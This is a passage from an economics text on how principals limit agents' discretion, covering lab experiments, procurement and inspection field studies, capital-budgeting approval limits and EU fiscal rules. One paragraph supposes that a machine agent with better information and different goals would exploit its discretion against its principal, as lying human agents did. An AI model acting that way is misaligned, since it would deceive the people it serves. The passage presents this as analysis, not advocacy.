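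Only one kind of mistake is possible in each of the top and bottom rows, so they can't show whether people tend to be too strict or too lenient. Both mistakes are possible in the middle row, where 23% of principals were too strict and 14% were too lenient. This tendency to keep control is much weaker than in the card game.

Subjects also played rounds in which the principal first chose between letting the agent decide within a permitted set and making the decision with the agent's advice. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, report results for the first 230 subjects. Principals delegated in 40% of cases when the chance of conflict was 25%, and in 36% when it was 40%. They earned slightly more when they kept the decision than when they delegated (76.5 against 74.2 points at the lower chance of conflict, and 71.6 against 65.4 at the higher),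 though neither difference was statistically significant.

Agents lied in about 95% of the cases where interests conflicted, but their advice was still useful because they almost always told the truth when interests agreed, and they didn't all tell the same lie. An agent who falsely claimed that C was best for both took a risk, because principals believed him only about half the time and otherwise usually chose A, which he liked least. Many agents therefore pretended that B, the compromise, was best. The principal's unpredictability deters exaggeration much as a lottery does, and no fixed permitted set can reproduce it. In theory, this kind of advice beats the best permitted set at both of these conflict levels, unlike advice in the standard model, where the bias is constant.

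### How agents react to limits

A limit may also backfire if the agent resents it. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). The agent has 120 points and decides how many to give the principal, who receives two for each point given. Before the agent decides, the principal can impose a minimum. A purely selfish agent would give nothing without a minimum and exactly the minimum with one, so imposing one should always leave the principal better off.

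Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum. Agents gave about 23 points on average when she left them free and about 17.5 when she imposed a minimum of 10. Many agents who reacted this way described the minimum as a sign of distrust.

Later repetitions of the experiment weakened this result. When subjects played for real money, the principals' loss of goodwill usually did not outweigh their gain from imposing a minimum. The loss did outweigh the gain among 228 subjects who received a flat fee whatever they chose, so resentment may be stronger when acting on it costs nothing.

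Dominguez Martinez and Sloof found little resentment among agents whose choices were restricted. When the principal had banned project C and both players would have preferred it, the agent could choose B, which earned each of them 10 points, or punish her by choosing A, which earned them both nothing. Agents chose A in only 5–7% of cases. When principals permitted all three projects and interests conflicted, some agents repaid the trust, choosing the compromise B over their own favourite in 15–25% of cases.

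The two kinds of experiment probably produce different results because the agent in Falk and Kosfeld's game saves money by giving less, whereas in the project game he has to give up his own money to hurt the principal. A principal who depends on an agent's voluntary effort therefore has more reason to worry about imposing limits than one who only needs him to choose among projects.

### What carries over to other settings

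The stakes were small, with Zurich subjects earning about 33.5 Swiss francs for an hour and Amsterdam subjects €20 to €26 on average for two hours. A dislike of being overruled might matter less when a bad decision costs millions, but it might matter more to an executive whose career rests on her authority. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people who earned their authority may be even more reluctant to share it than students who received it by chance.

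The experimenters also removed several problems that real principals face. They told subjects the payoffs and the odds of conflict, so principals never had to estimate the agent's bias. The software enforced every handover and ban, so these experiments don't test whether a principal would keep to a limit after it became inconvenient. Partners changed from round to round, which left little chance to build the reputations that sustain informal authority inside firms. Subjects had only three projects to choose from, so nobody had to decide where on a continuous scale to set a cap.

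None of these experiments used a machine as the agent. The findings most likely to apply to machines are those that follow from the agent's objective. Any agent that knows more than the principal and pursues something different from what she wants has reason to use its discretion as the Amsterdam agents did when interests conflicted. Players without authority made less effort and agents resented a minimum, but these reactions depend on human feelings that a machine may lack. If it does lack them, tight limits do the principal less harm than they would with a human agent. This would have to be measured for each system, since a machine could behave similarly for other reasons, such as having learned to from human examples.

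A person who sets the limits on a machine's discretion is still reluctant to give up the decision, and may demand a premium for doing so. It is an open question whether people mind being overruled by software more or less than by a colleague.

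## Field studies of discretion among officials and employees

In the Amsterdam experiment, the researchers chose how often the two players' interests conflicted, so they could calculate the best permitted set. Field researchers usually see only whether results improved or worsened when officials had more freedom. The change depends on both what the officials know and how biased they are.

The standard model shows how the two combine. The best fixed action loses the variance of the state, σ². If the agent's information is imperfect and removes only *V* of that variance, full discretion loses σ² − *V* + *b*² and therefore lowers the loss by

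$$V-b^2.$$

Almost any field result fits this formula, because one can explain a benefit from discretion by saying that the officials knew a lot, and a harm by saying that they were biased. Explaining why studies disagree therefore requires measuring *V* or *b* separately from the result.

### When the overseer causes the delay

In Punjab, Pakistan, procurement officers buy supplies for government offices, and monitors must approve the purchases. For *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), Bandiera, Best and colleagues worked with the provincial government to shift authority from monitors to officers and to introduce financial incentives. They assigned these changes at random, separately and together, among 600 officers in 26 districts. Shifting authority alone reduced the prices that officers paid by 9%, without reducing quality.

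The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Incentives did little on average and worked only where the monitor didn't delay approvals.

An officer with a slow monitor can't do much to earn a bonus until he has more authority, because he doesn't control when a purchase goes through. An officer with a prompt monitor already has most of the control he needs, so more autonomy adds little, but a bonus gives him a reason to look for better prices. Officers with more autonomy also spent more time on procurement, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict, though the extra time lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays.

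The standard model assumes that without discretion, decisions fall to a headquarters that chooses sensibly with the little it knows, but in Punjab they fell to a monitor with his own habits and interests. Taking power away from a bad monitor can lower prices even if the officers are quite biased, so the 9% fall in prices doesn't show that the officers were trustworthy.

Bandiera and colleagues randomised which officers got autonomy but not which monitor each officer had, so districts with slow monitors may differ in other ways that make autonomy more useful, such as having suppliers who are less willing to wait for payment. The experiment also dealt with purchases whose quality the researchers could compare. An official with the same freedom over building a hospital could save money in ways much harder to detect.

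### How much an inspector's judgment is worth

The Indian state of Gujarat has strict limits on industrial pollution and too few inspectors to enforce them. The rules require a minimum number of inspections for each plant, but the state's pollution control board often does fewer and chooses which plants to visit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, tested what would happen if the board carried out more inspections but couldn't choose where the extra ones went.

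The trial covered 960 heavily polluting plants, split evenly between a treatment group and a comparison group. In the year before the experiment, the average plant had about 1.2 inspections. According to *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the trial by the research network J-PAL, each plant in the treatment group was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three a year.

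Inspections doubled, but plants hardly became cleaner. At the end of the study, about 60% of pollution readings in the comparison group met the legal standard. The share in the treatment group was only two or three percentage points higher, a difference barely distinguishable from chance.

The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the board chose, and the board rarely acted against other plants. Records in Duflo and colleagues' supplement imply that the board took no further action about 70% of the time even when a plant's last reading was more than five times the limit. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which group a plant was in, and they treated similar readings similarly. The extra inspections therefore probably had little effect because of which plants inspectors visited, not because officials ignored their reports. In the 2014 version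 of the paper, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a plant in the treatment group about half as much as one in the comparison group.

The experiment changed both the number of inspections and the method of choosing plants. To separate the two effects, Duflo and colleagues built a model in which the board has a rough idea of how dirty each plant is and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. They estimate that half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while the plants the board expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Their simulations imply that inspections the board assigns reduce pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

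The board achieved this even though, by the same estimates, it had poor information about pollution. Discretion can therefore be worth having even when *V* is far below σ². It only has to do better than the rule that would replace it, and a lottery uses no information.

The estimate assumes that the board wants to reduce pollution as much as it can. If some inspectors avoid dirty plants because the owners have friends in government, this would probably appear in the model as poor information. A different rule, such as sending inspectors to plants with bad past readings, might also have done better than a lottery.

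### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied managers who could ignore a formula's recommendation. Fifteen firms that employed low-skilled service workers introduced a job test that rated applicants green, yellow or red by their likely performance. The firms introduced the test at different times across 131 locations, according to an earlier version of the paper by Li, Hoffman and Kahn, so the researchers could compare locations that already had the test with those that didn't yet. The

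study covered 300,000 hires, according to *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article in the recruitment trade publication ERE. Workers hired after a location adopted the test stayed in the job roughly 15% longer.

Managers often made exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one was available. The frequency of exceptions doesn't show whether a manager's judgment is good. A manager who learns a lot in interviews will make many exceptions, and so will one who favors applicants like himself. But if exceptions mostly reflect good information, managers who make more of them should get better workers from similar applicants.

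Managers who appeared to overrule a hiring test more often than others with similar pools of applicants made worse hires on average. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they have information the test doesn't capture.

A manager who trusts his interviews too much wants what the firm wants but misreads the evidence, so he is mistaken but not quite biased in the standard model's sense. The firm could try to correct him by showing him how his past exceptions turned out, whereas a manager who hires his friends presumably knows already.

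The evidence comes from differences between managers and over time, because the firms didn't randomly forbid exceptions. A manager where workers quit easily may have to make more exceptions because the green applicants take other jobs. Hoffman and colleagues compare similar applicant pools to reduce this problem, but they can't observe everything the manager knows about the local labour market. Firms may also care about aspects of work that length of service doesn't capture.

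The result also does not imply that firms should ban exceptions. A manager whose exceptions are bad on average may still be right to reject a high-scoring applicant who was abusive in the interview. A firm could give each manager a small number of exceptions, like the shared budgets described earlier. Managers would then have to save them for the cases they were most confident about, though a biased manager might use them all on friends.

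### How bunching reveals evasion

Governments often let officials choose suppliers more freely for small contracts than for large ones. The United States awarded $835 billion in federal contracts in 2018, according to BSE Focus' *Towards optimal regulation in public contracting*. Officials can use a simplified procedure for purchases below a threshold but must follow a longer, more complex one above it.

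A threshold of this kind differs from the limits in the models because the agent can influence which side of it he is on. He may estimate a contract's value before asking for bids, and he can trim the work, understate the estimate or split a purchase in two. *41 U.S.C. § 1901 Simplified Acquisition Procedures* forbids officials to split a purchase to get under the federal threshold, but an outsider looking at one contract for $99,000 cannot tell what it would have cost without the rule.

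Evasion becomes visible in data on thousands of contracts. Suppose a country's threshold is $100,000, and from the usual pattern of contract values we would expect about 100 contracts in each $10,000 range around it.

| Contract value | Expected contracts | Actual contracts |
|---|---|---|
| $80,000–90,000 | 100 | 100 |
| $90,000–100,000 | 100 | 150 |
| $100,000–110,000 | 100 | 65 |
| $110,000–120,000 | 100 | 85 |
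| $120,000–130,000 | 100 | 100 |

There are 50 more contracts than expected just below the threshold and 50 fewer than expected above it, so officials seem to have moved about 50 contracts below the threshold. Economists call the excess *bunching*. They estimate the expected numbers by fitting a smooth curve to the contracts well away from the threshold and extending it across the range near the threshold.

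The number of purchases missing from above a threshold may differ from the number of extra purchases just below it. If an official splits a $110,000 purchase into two equal parts or gives up on it, the purchase disappears from above the threshold without adding to the bunching just below. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found substantial bunching at the US threshold, and found that the extra scrutiny above it changed the size of some contracts and discouraged other purchases altogether.

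Contracts may bunch just below a threshold because officials want more discretion, or because people like round numbers and thresholds are usually round. A change in the law can separate the two causes, because a preference for round numbers shouldn't change with the threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of procurement contracts*, studied a Czech reform that created new thresholds below which public bodies could choose in advance which firms might compete. They found that contracts then bunched just below the new thresholds. The effect was strong in construction and services and weaker in goods, perhaps because the value of a road repair is easier to misstate than the value of 200 desks. Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus (2025), in *Discretion and political favoritism*, used further changes to the Czech thresholds in 2012 and 2016 and again found bunching.

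In Italian data, the Forum for Research on Eastern Europe and Emerging Economies (2015) found the clearest bunching at one large, government-owned company that manages projects nationwide. Local administrations and smaller central buyers bunched much less.

### Why comparisons at a threshold can mislead

Bunching undermines comparisons between contracts just below the threshold and contracts just above it, a method of measuring the effect of discretion that economists call a regression discontinuity design. If officials couldn't influence the values, a $99,000 contract and a $101,000 one would be alike except for the procedure. But officials do move some contracts, and those are unlikely to be typical.

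Suppose 100 contracts would fall on each side of the threshold if officials didn't move any. On each side, 20 are jobs that officials want to give to friends, with average cost overruns of 20%, and the other 80 have average overruns of 10%. Suppose also that the procedure doesn't affect how any contract turns out. If officials move the 20 friends' jobs from above the threshold to below it, where they have discretion, the average overrun is 13.3% below and 10% above. Discretion appears to raise overruns by a third, although it has no effect. If officials instead move jobs for which they know an unusually reliable local builder, discretion looks better than it is.

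Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018), in *The effect of discretion on procurement performance*, used a discontinuity design to study Italian public works. Above a threshold, buyers had to hold an open auction, and below it they could more easily choose whom to invite. Discretion made the same firm more likely to win repeatedly. It did not worsen the observed outcomes and may have improved them. The results held after controlling for regional differences in corruption, social capital and court efficiency. Those controls help if buyers in corrupt regions differ from buyers elsewhere, but they wouldn't correct for a buyer who chose which of his own contracts to place below the threshold.

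Repeat wins are also hard to interpret, because a buyer may keep inviting the same builder for good work or for family ties. The outcomes that Coviello and colleagues report favour the first explanation, or at least mean that any favouritism did no visible damage.

Szucs (2024), in *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement*, studied a Hungarian reform that allowed buyers to avoid open auctions below a certain contract value. Outcomes jumped sharply at the threshold, but buyers had manipulated contract values to get below it, so he combined the timing of the reform with a model of how buyers choose contract values instead of relying on the jumps. He estimated that discretion raised prices, led to the selection of less productive contractors and benefited firms with political connections.

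### Why officials move contracts

The Czech evidence also suggests favouritism. Palguta and Pertold found that contracts that officials had manipulated were three times as likely to go to firms that could hide their owners. An honest official who only wants to avoid paperwork has no obvious reason to prefer such firms. The finding is evidence of bias regardless of how well the contracts turned out, though it doesn't prove corruption in any particular contract.

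Officials may also evade a rule because it is bad. Carril found that US contracts subject to more scrutiny performed worse after the award. A study summarized on the economics site VoxEU examined Italy, one of the countries that regulate procurement most strictly. It found that only administrations led by appointed officials, not elected ones, manipulated contract values to fall just below the thresholds. Manipulation reduced the number of bidders, but it also reduced delays and cost overruns, and the repeat winners were financially safer firms. When a reform moved the threshold and made manipulation less common, outcomes got worse.

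VoxEU's *Public procurement* discusses a contrasting Italian study by Baltrunaite, Giorgiantonio, Mocetti and Orlando, who compared municipal works before and after a reform that gave officials more discretion. After the reform, more contracts went to politically connected firms, and the winning firms were less productive. These effects were concentrated in lower-quality procurement agencies.

Both studies are from Italy, so national differences in corruption can't explain the whole disagreement. But the studies measured different things. A less productive firm with good connections might still finish a simple job on time, so discretion could improve delivery while worsening the choice of firms. The kind of agency also matters, because a single national threshold gives the same freedom to competent buyers and to those who favor their friends, and the studies suggest that Italy has both.

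### Which employees get more freedom

Private firms can tailor discretion to the individual employee. Lo, Dessein and colleagues (2016), in *Price Delegation and Performance Pay*, studied industrial firms that let salespeople offer customers a discount from the list price, up to a maximum. This limit sets a minimum price, which suits a salesperson who cares more about closing the sale than about the profit on it. He will want to charge too little, much as the manager in the original example wants to spend too much.

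Ghosh, Lafontaine and Lo surveyed 261 firms and collected data on one salesperson in each. In an earlier version of their paper, *Delegation and Pay-for-performance*, they reported that salespeople had more pricing authority when they had better local information, and less when coordination within the firm mattered more. Both patterns are what we would expect if firms weigh *V* against the harm a poorly aligned price could do.

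This evidence shows how firms set limits, but not whether those limits are good. Sales managers may give more freedom to people they trust and then describe them as well informed. A survey at a single point in time also can't show how profits would have changed if a firm had doubled the maximum discount. Evidence on approval limits for investment has the same problems.

### Did anyone measure information and bias?

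These studies give only partial evidence on the two quantities in the formula.

| Study | Agent's information | Agent's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Bandiera and colleagues | Inferred from prices | Inferred from prices, though they observed the monitors' delays directly |
| Duflo and colleagues | Estimated with the help of random inspections | Assumed to be zero |
| Hoffman and colleagues | Inferred from the quality of hires | Inferred from the quality of hires |
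| Coviello and colleagues | Inferred from contract outcomes | Inferred from contract outcomes |
| Carril | Inferred from contract outcomes | Inferred from contract outcomes |
| Szucs | Inferred from contract outcomes | Partly observed through political connections |
| Palguta and Pertold | Not measured | Partly observed through hidden ownership |
| Lo and colleagues | Survey answers | At most indirectly, through how firms pay |

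None of the studies measures both how well informed agents are and how closely their interests match the principal's. A reasonable explanation for the conflicting results is that discretion helps principals when agents are well informed and well aligned, and harms them in the opposite case, but the studies don't test this properly. The best support comes from studies with a separate measure of one of the two factors, such as the monitors' delays in Punjab and the political connections in Hungary.

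A principal can judge from outcomes alone whether to grant discretion, but not how to limit it. Suppose two managers each lower headquarters' loss by 0.02 when given full discretion. The first has *V* = 0.03 and a bias of $1 million (*b*² = 0.01). The second knows much more (*V* = 0.08) but has a bias of about $2.4 million (*b*² = 0.06). A field study would report the same benefit for both. If their estimates are evenly spread, adding the best cap raises the benefit to only about 0.022 for the first manager but doubles it to 0.040 for the second.

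## Spending authority inside companies

Companies usually limit a manager's spending by the size of each project. He can approve small projects himself but needs his superior's approval for larger ones, and the largest go further up. A company writes these limits into a delegation-of-authority schedule. An imaginary manufacturer might use this one:

| Who can approve | Cost of one project |
|---|---|
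| Plant manager | Up to $250,000 |
| Division head | Up to $2 million |
| Chief executive | Up to $10 million |
| Board | Any amount |

Approvals often come with conditions. Kyunttsel, an economist who ran an engineering company, writes in a guest article for the finance publication CFO that approvals typically lapse after a set period. Under variance rules, a project also goes back to committee when its cost or scope crosses a threshold.

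Suppose the manufacturer allows overruns of up to 10%. A plant manager can then spend $275,000 on a project he approved at $250,000. But on a $30 million project approved by the board, the same rule allows an extra $3 million, which is more than a division head could approve as a new project. So a percentage rule also needs a dollar limit.

### Why headquarters checks only some requests

In *The Capital Budgeting Process*, Harris and Raviv (1996) study a manager who always wants more capital, even when his project doesn't justify it. Headquarters gives him an initial allocation. He can ask for more, but headquarters may then audit the project.

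Their model has three possible levels of productivity, but two are enough to show how the rule works. Suppose a poor project warrants $2 million, a good one warrants $8 million, and the two are equally likely. Headquarters has the squared loss of the standard model, and an audit adds 0.15 to its loss, as much as missing the right sum by $3.9 million. A manager caught lying gets nothing. The best rule of this kind is as follows.

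| Project | What the manager does | What he gets | What the project warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Keeps the initial allocation | $3 million | $2 million |
| Good, no audit (43% of requests) | Asks for more | $7 million | $8 million |
| Good, audit (57% of requests) | Asks for more | $8 million | $8 million |

If a manager with a poor project asked for more, he would have a 43% chance of getting $7 million and would otherwise get nothing. That averages $3 million, the same as his initial allocation, so he would gain nothing by asking. If headquarters cut the initial allocation to $2 million, it would have to audit 71% of requests to deter him. If it kept the allocation at $3 million but gave $8 million to managers whose requests it didn't audit, it would have to audit 63%. Headquarters accepts giving some projects too much and others too little because this requires fewer audits. Its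 average loss is 0.050, compared with 0.075 if it audits every request and 0.090 if it gives every project $5 million.

Harris and Raviv likewise find that headquarters can overinvest when capital is unproductive and underinvest when it is productive. In their model, both errors are part of the best available procedure, though an outsider might blame them on poor judgment or office politics.

In the simplified version, headquarters would find it hard to stick to the procedure. Only managers with good projects ask for more, so once headquarters receives a request, it would rather skip the audit and pay the full $8 million. If managers expect that, those with poor projects will ask too.

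*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) extends the model to two projects. Headquarters sets one initial limit for both, and the manager divides it between them, as with the shared budgets discussed earlier. Delegation saves the cost of investigating proposals, so headquarters should delegate more when investigations are expensive. If a company finds its research laboratory harder to assess than its warehouses, it may therefore give the laboratory more freedom, even if it trusts both managers equally.

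### A spending account that carries over

A division manager has new projects every year, so headquarters can also discipline him by adjusting how much he can spend later. Malenko (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Capital Budgeting*, studies a manager who alone sees when projects arrive and how good they are, and who gets a private benefit from every dollar he invests. In the basic model, headquarters can't observe how projects turn out, so it can't base his pay on the results.

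Under Malenko's conditions, the best arrangement combines a spending account with a threshold for individual projects. The manager can spend from the account as he likes, and headquarters tops it up over time. If a project deserves more than the threshold, he passes it to headquarters, which audits it and pays for all of it without touching his account. If the audit shows that the project doesn't deserve that much, he loses his whole balance.

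The account works because spending now leaves the manager less to spend later. Suppose he gets a benefit worth 25 cents from each dollar he invests and discounts the future at 12% a year. If he leaves a dollar in an account that grows by 12%, he can invest $1.12 next year and get a benefit of 28 cents, which is worth 25 cents to him today. So he gains nothing by rushing to fund a poor project. When he also expects headquarters to fund some large projects, the account should grow more slowly, because those projects already give him part of his future benefit.

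This incentive is fragile because the manager is indifferent about when he spends. Malenko assumes that an indifferent manager does what is best for headquarters, but a manager who expects to change jobs next year would have a reason to empty the account before he leaves.

Paying for a large project from the account also uses up money that the manager might need for good projects later. This harm to headquarters grows with the size of the project, whereas an audit costs the same for any project. Above some size, the harm exceeds the cost of an audit, so headquarters should audit the project even if the account could cover it.

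Malenko finds that if headquarters can choose between a cheap audit that is sometimes inconclusive and an expensive one that always works, it should use the cheap one for medium-sized projects and the expensive one for the largest. This resembles a schedule with several levels of approval. After an inconclusive audit, the manager may have to pay part of the cost from his account, which discourages him from exaggerating. The thresholds in Malenko's model change with the balance in the account, whereas those in real schedules are usually fixed sums.

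Many organisations cancel whatever a department hasn't spent by the end of the year, which encourages it to find something to spend the money on. *Ending Wasteful Year-End Spending* (Siemroth, 2023) studies a two-period model in which the agent can misuse funds for private benefit. The best rule lets him carry over some, and sometimes all, of the unused money. In most cases, the principal should audit only spending above a certain level, but allowing money to carry over can change which spending she should audit.

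### Approval or delegation

*Decision Processes, Agency Problems, and Information* (Marino and Matsusaka, 2005) compares procedures that delegate parts of spending decisions to a manager with procedures that let headquarters reject projects. Under delegation, the company carries out too many projects. If headquarters can reject projects, the manager distorts what he reveals about their quality.

A simple example, which is not their model, shows the trade-off. Suppose half of all projects would earn $4 million and the other half would lose $3 million, but the manager wants to do them all. If the manager decides, the average project earns $0.5 million. If headquarters decides, a manager with a good project might prove its quality by scaling it down to a size that a manager with a bad one wouldn't copy. If the smaller version earns $2.5 million, the average is $1.25 million, because headquarters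 rejects the bad projects and they earn nothing. But if the good project must shrink so far that it earns only $0.5 million, the average falls to $0.25 million, and headquarters would do better to let the manager decide.

Marino and Matsusaka find that the best procedure depends on how severe the conflict of interest is, how good the information is and how risky the project is. Graham, Harvey and Puri (2015) write in *Capital allocation and delegation of decision-making authority within firms* that the model predicts headquarters will delegate when managers with poor projects can easily imitate those with good ones, because the right to reject projects is then of little use. It also predicts that headquarters will keep control when projects have high potential, because good and bad projects are then easier to tell apart.

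### What companies report

Halac and Yared cite surveys by Ross (1986) and Taggart (1987) in which division managers have a budget limit but can ask for more if they document the project. Malenko describes a typical firm in Ross's sample, where a plant manager decides on small projects and passes larger ones to a higher level.

*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024) provides more recent evidence, from a questionnaire mailed to 992 firms in April 2010. Malenko reports results for 115 firms from an earlier version of the study. Of these, 97% required central approval for investments above a formal threshold. Firms made an estimated 40% of their capital expenditure without central approval. More than 70% of the finance chiefs believed that division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did, and the survey also found that these managers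 like to run large divisions. The assumptions about information and bias therefore look reasonable for these firms. But only about 12% of the firms contacted replied, so the percentages may not describe companies in general.

To study decisions nearer the top, Graham and colleagues surveyed about 10,700 chief executives in February 2006 and received 1,180 replies from the United States. Most of the firms were private, and the median firm had annual sales of $62 million. The researchers asked who on the management team had the most input into five kinds of decision. Answers ranged from 1, if the chief executive decided alone, to 7, if others decided.

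| Decision | Chief executive decides almost alone (1 or 2) | Others decide almost entirely (6 or 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 46.5% | 4.7% |
| Mix of debt and equity | 39.5% | 4.7% |
| Payments to shareholders | 38.7% | 3.6% |
| Dividing capital among divisions | 38.1% | 4.2% |
| Investment | 36.3% | 2.5% |

Graham and colleagues conclude that chief executives delegate most when they need information from inside the firm. Chief executives need this information more for investment than for acquisitions, where their own view of the wider market is more useful. But the average answers barely differed, at 2.9 for acquisitions and 3.0 for each of the other decisions. Chief executives were also least likely to leave investment decisions to others, so the table is better evidence that they share these decisions than that they hand them over.

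The differences between firms are clearer. Graham and colleagues sorted the answers into three levels of delegation and estimated the odds of a higher level. In their simplest comparison, the odds were about twice as high in firms with sales above $1 billion and about 49% higher in firms with more than two business segments. The odds were a third lower when the chief executive had held the job for more than eight years. Firms that had made several recent acquisitions delegated investment and capital allocation more than firms that had made just one.

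This pattern fits Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a boss delegates when she is overloaded and keeps the decisions she understands well. Long tenure also made less difference to investment decisions than to acquisitions, as we would expect if a chief executive's experience is a poor substitute for knowledge of a particular plant. But these characteristics explain only a small part of the variation between firms. The survey also can't show what caused the differences, since a chief executive who delegates well may find it easier to build a large company.

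There was less support for the prediction from Marino and Matsusaka's model. Chief executives who expected fast sales growth delegated somewhat less in the simplest comparison, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when Graham and colleagues controlled for more characteristics. Expected sales growth is only a rough measure of a project's potential, so this is weak evidence against the model.

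None of these results directly describes a plant manager's spending limit, but Graham and colleagues cite a study that comes closer. Colombo and Delmastro (2004) surveyed 438 Italian metalworking firms about plant-level decisions, including capital spending. Large firms and firms facing urgent tasks delegated these decisions more often. Firms with several plants delegated less, whereas Graham and colleagues found more delegation in firms with several segments. The findings may differ because a firm with several plants needs more coordination between them but may still leave financial decisions to senior executives other than the chief executive.

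### Splitting and understating projects

A spending limit on each project gives a manager a reason to make one project look like several. Suppose a plant manager with a $250,000 limit wants a production line that costs $600,000 and would earn only $450,000. His division head would reject it, so he orders it in three parts of $200,000 each.

Once the manager has bought two parts, the division head may have to let him finish even if she discovers the scheme, because the first $400,000 is gone and another $200,000 will now produce $450,000. Understating a project's cost works the same way. By the time an overrun triggers a review, finishing the project may be worth the extra cost, even though headquarters would never have approved it at its full price. Reviewing overruns therefore protects headquarters only if the review comes early enough to cancel the project or if the manager is penalized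 for a bad estimate.

As described earlier, researchers can detect such behaviour in public procurement by looking for contracts bunched just below a threshold. Companies rarely publish their internal requests, so outsiders can't easily do the same for them. A company's own auditors can look for bunching, and for several orders from the same plant that only make sense together. These patterns may reflect slow approval as much as bad projects, because a manager whose division head takes four months to reply has a reason to split good projects too.

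Under Malenko's arrangement, splitting a project into three orders would give the manager no extra money to spend, because each order would reduce an account that he needs for other projects. If the project is good and large, he would rather send it to headquarters, which will pay for it without drawing on his account. A limit on each project is therefore much harder to evade when the company combines it with a limit on the total. The manager may still split a project to avoid delay, but he has to give up other spending to do it.

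### Other explanations for the limits

The models predict thresholds and several levels of approval, but companies could have them for other reasons. A division head with ten free hours a week will check the largest requests first, because a 5% saving on $2 million is worth more than a 5% saving on $20,000. She would do this even if every manager shared her goals and she were looking only for honest mistakes.

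A company that sets approval limits to control bias should give higher limits to managers whose interests match its own, while one that sets them to save time should raise them when the people who review requests are busy. The results on overloaded chief executives support the explanation based on time, but Graham and colleagues had no measure of subordinates' bias, so they couldn't test the explanation based on bias. They found that firms consider a division manager's reputation when they allocate capital. A firm may therefore adjust budgets for differences between managers while giving everyone with the same job title the same approval limit.

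Legal liability could also matter, because directors may want a record that they approved any transaction large enough to end up in court. Graham and colleagues found that chief executives delegate slightly more in listed companies, where shareholders can sue, than in unlisted ones, though the difference was only marginally significant. We might expect the opposite if liability concerns made chief executives keep decisions to themselves. The finding is only weak evidence about boards, since a board may insist on formally approving a decision that the chief executive has left to others.

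Habit is easiest to recognise when conditions change. With 3% annual inflation, a $1 million limit that nobody updates loses 45% of its value in 20 years, so the company becomes stricter without deciding to. Another test is to see what happens when projects become easier to check. Malenko cites Giroud (2013), who studied new airline routes that made distant plants easier to monitor and found that investment and productivity rose. Malenko suggests applying the same method to data on capital approvals. If companies follow the model, headquarters should review a larger share of a plant's projects after a new route opens, whereas the limits should stay the same if companies follow habit.

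The evidence supports the general form of the models, which is discretion over small sums and review of large ones. It doesn't show that companies set the right limits, or that they set them for the reasons in the models.

### Cheap actions that can do great harm

A spending limit sends expensive decisions to review, but these may not be the dangerous ones. Suppose a review costs the manufacturer $10,000 in staff time and catches any mistake. The table gives invented figures for three decisions a plant manager might make.

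| Decision | Spending | Harm if it goes wrong | Chance of that | Expected harm | Reviewed under a $250,000 limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy standard forklifts that are easy to resell | $400,000 | $60,000 | 5% | $3,000 | Yes |
| Change the billing software | $3,000 | $4 million | 1% | $40,000 | No |
| Sign a contract with unlimited liability | $0 | $20 million | 0.5% | $100,000 | No |

The limit triggers a review of the forklifts, where a review costs more than it saves, but not of the software change or the contract, where one would be worthwhile. Lowering the limit to $2,000 would catch the software change, but it would also catch thousands of harmless purchases and still miss the contract.

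Headquarters in Malenko's model can rely on size because a project's quality determines how much money it deserves, and the harm from leaving it unaudited rises with that amount. These assumptions are reasonable for a choice between a small factory and a large one, but they don't hold for an action whose main cost falls on customers or arrives years later in a lawsuit. The Wells Fargo employees described earlier needed almost no money to open accounts without customers' knowledge, so no limit on branch spending would have stopped them.

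A company can deal with some of these cases by requiring approval for certain kinds of action whatever they cost, such as accepting unlimited liability, disabling a safety system or releasing customer data. This covers only the dangers that someone has foreseen. The company could also have managers estimate the worst plausible loss from a decision, and limit their authority by that figure instead of the cost. But the manager who wants to go ahead would usually make the estimate, and he could understate the danger just as he can understate a price. Headquarters can at least check a price against an invoice afterwards, but an underestimated danger will usually leave no trace unless something goes wrong.

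## How fiscal and monetary limits have worked in practice

Unlike companies, governments publish their fiscal and monetary limits and the figures needed to check them, so anyone can see whether a limit held once it became inconvenient.

### Compliance with the EU's 3% limit

In the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, members of the European Union agreed to keep government deficits within 3% of GDP and government debt within 60%. The 3% figure was a political choice. President Mitterrand had asked French officials for a simple rule in 1981, when France's deficit was about 2.6%. The treaty also created a procedure for correcting excessive deficits, and the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 set out the procedure in more detail. Later reforms of the Pact added limits on spending growth and on the structural balance, which is the budget balance adjusted for the business cycle and one-off items.

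The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares each country's figures with these four rules and ignores the many legal exceptions. From 1998 to 2021, countries complied in just over half of cases. Compliance was two-thirds or more in Sweden, Denmark and Estonia, among others, and one-third or less in Portugal, Greece, Italy and France.

A government can meet the 3% limit without having been careful. In 2007, more than 80% of members met the deficit and debt rules, but far fewer met the two rules designed to correct for the business cycle. High tax revenue during the boom had made their budgets look sound, and the financial crisis then pushed many far past the limit.

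The EU also tried a tolerance band. From 2011, it treated a country as broadly compliant if it missed its required adjustment by no more than 0.5% of GDP in a year. Among countries that missed, the average shortfall then moved towards 0.5%. This suggests that governments used the margin as extra room, as delegation theory predicts when an agent's bias runs in one direction.

### Do the limits restrain governments?

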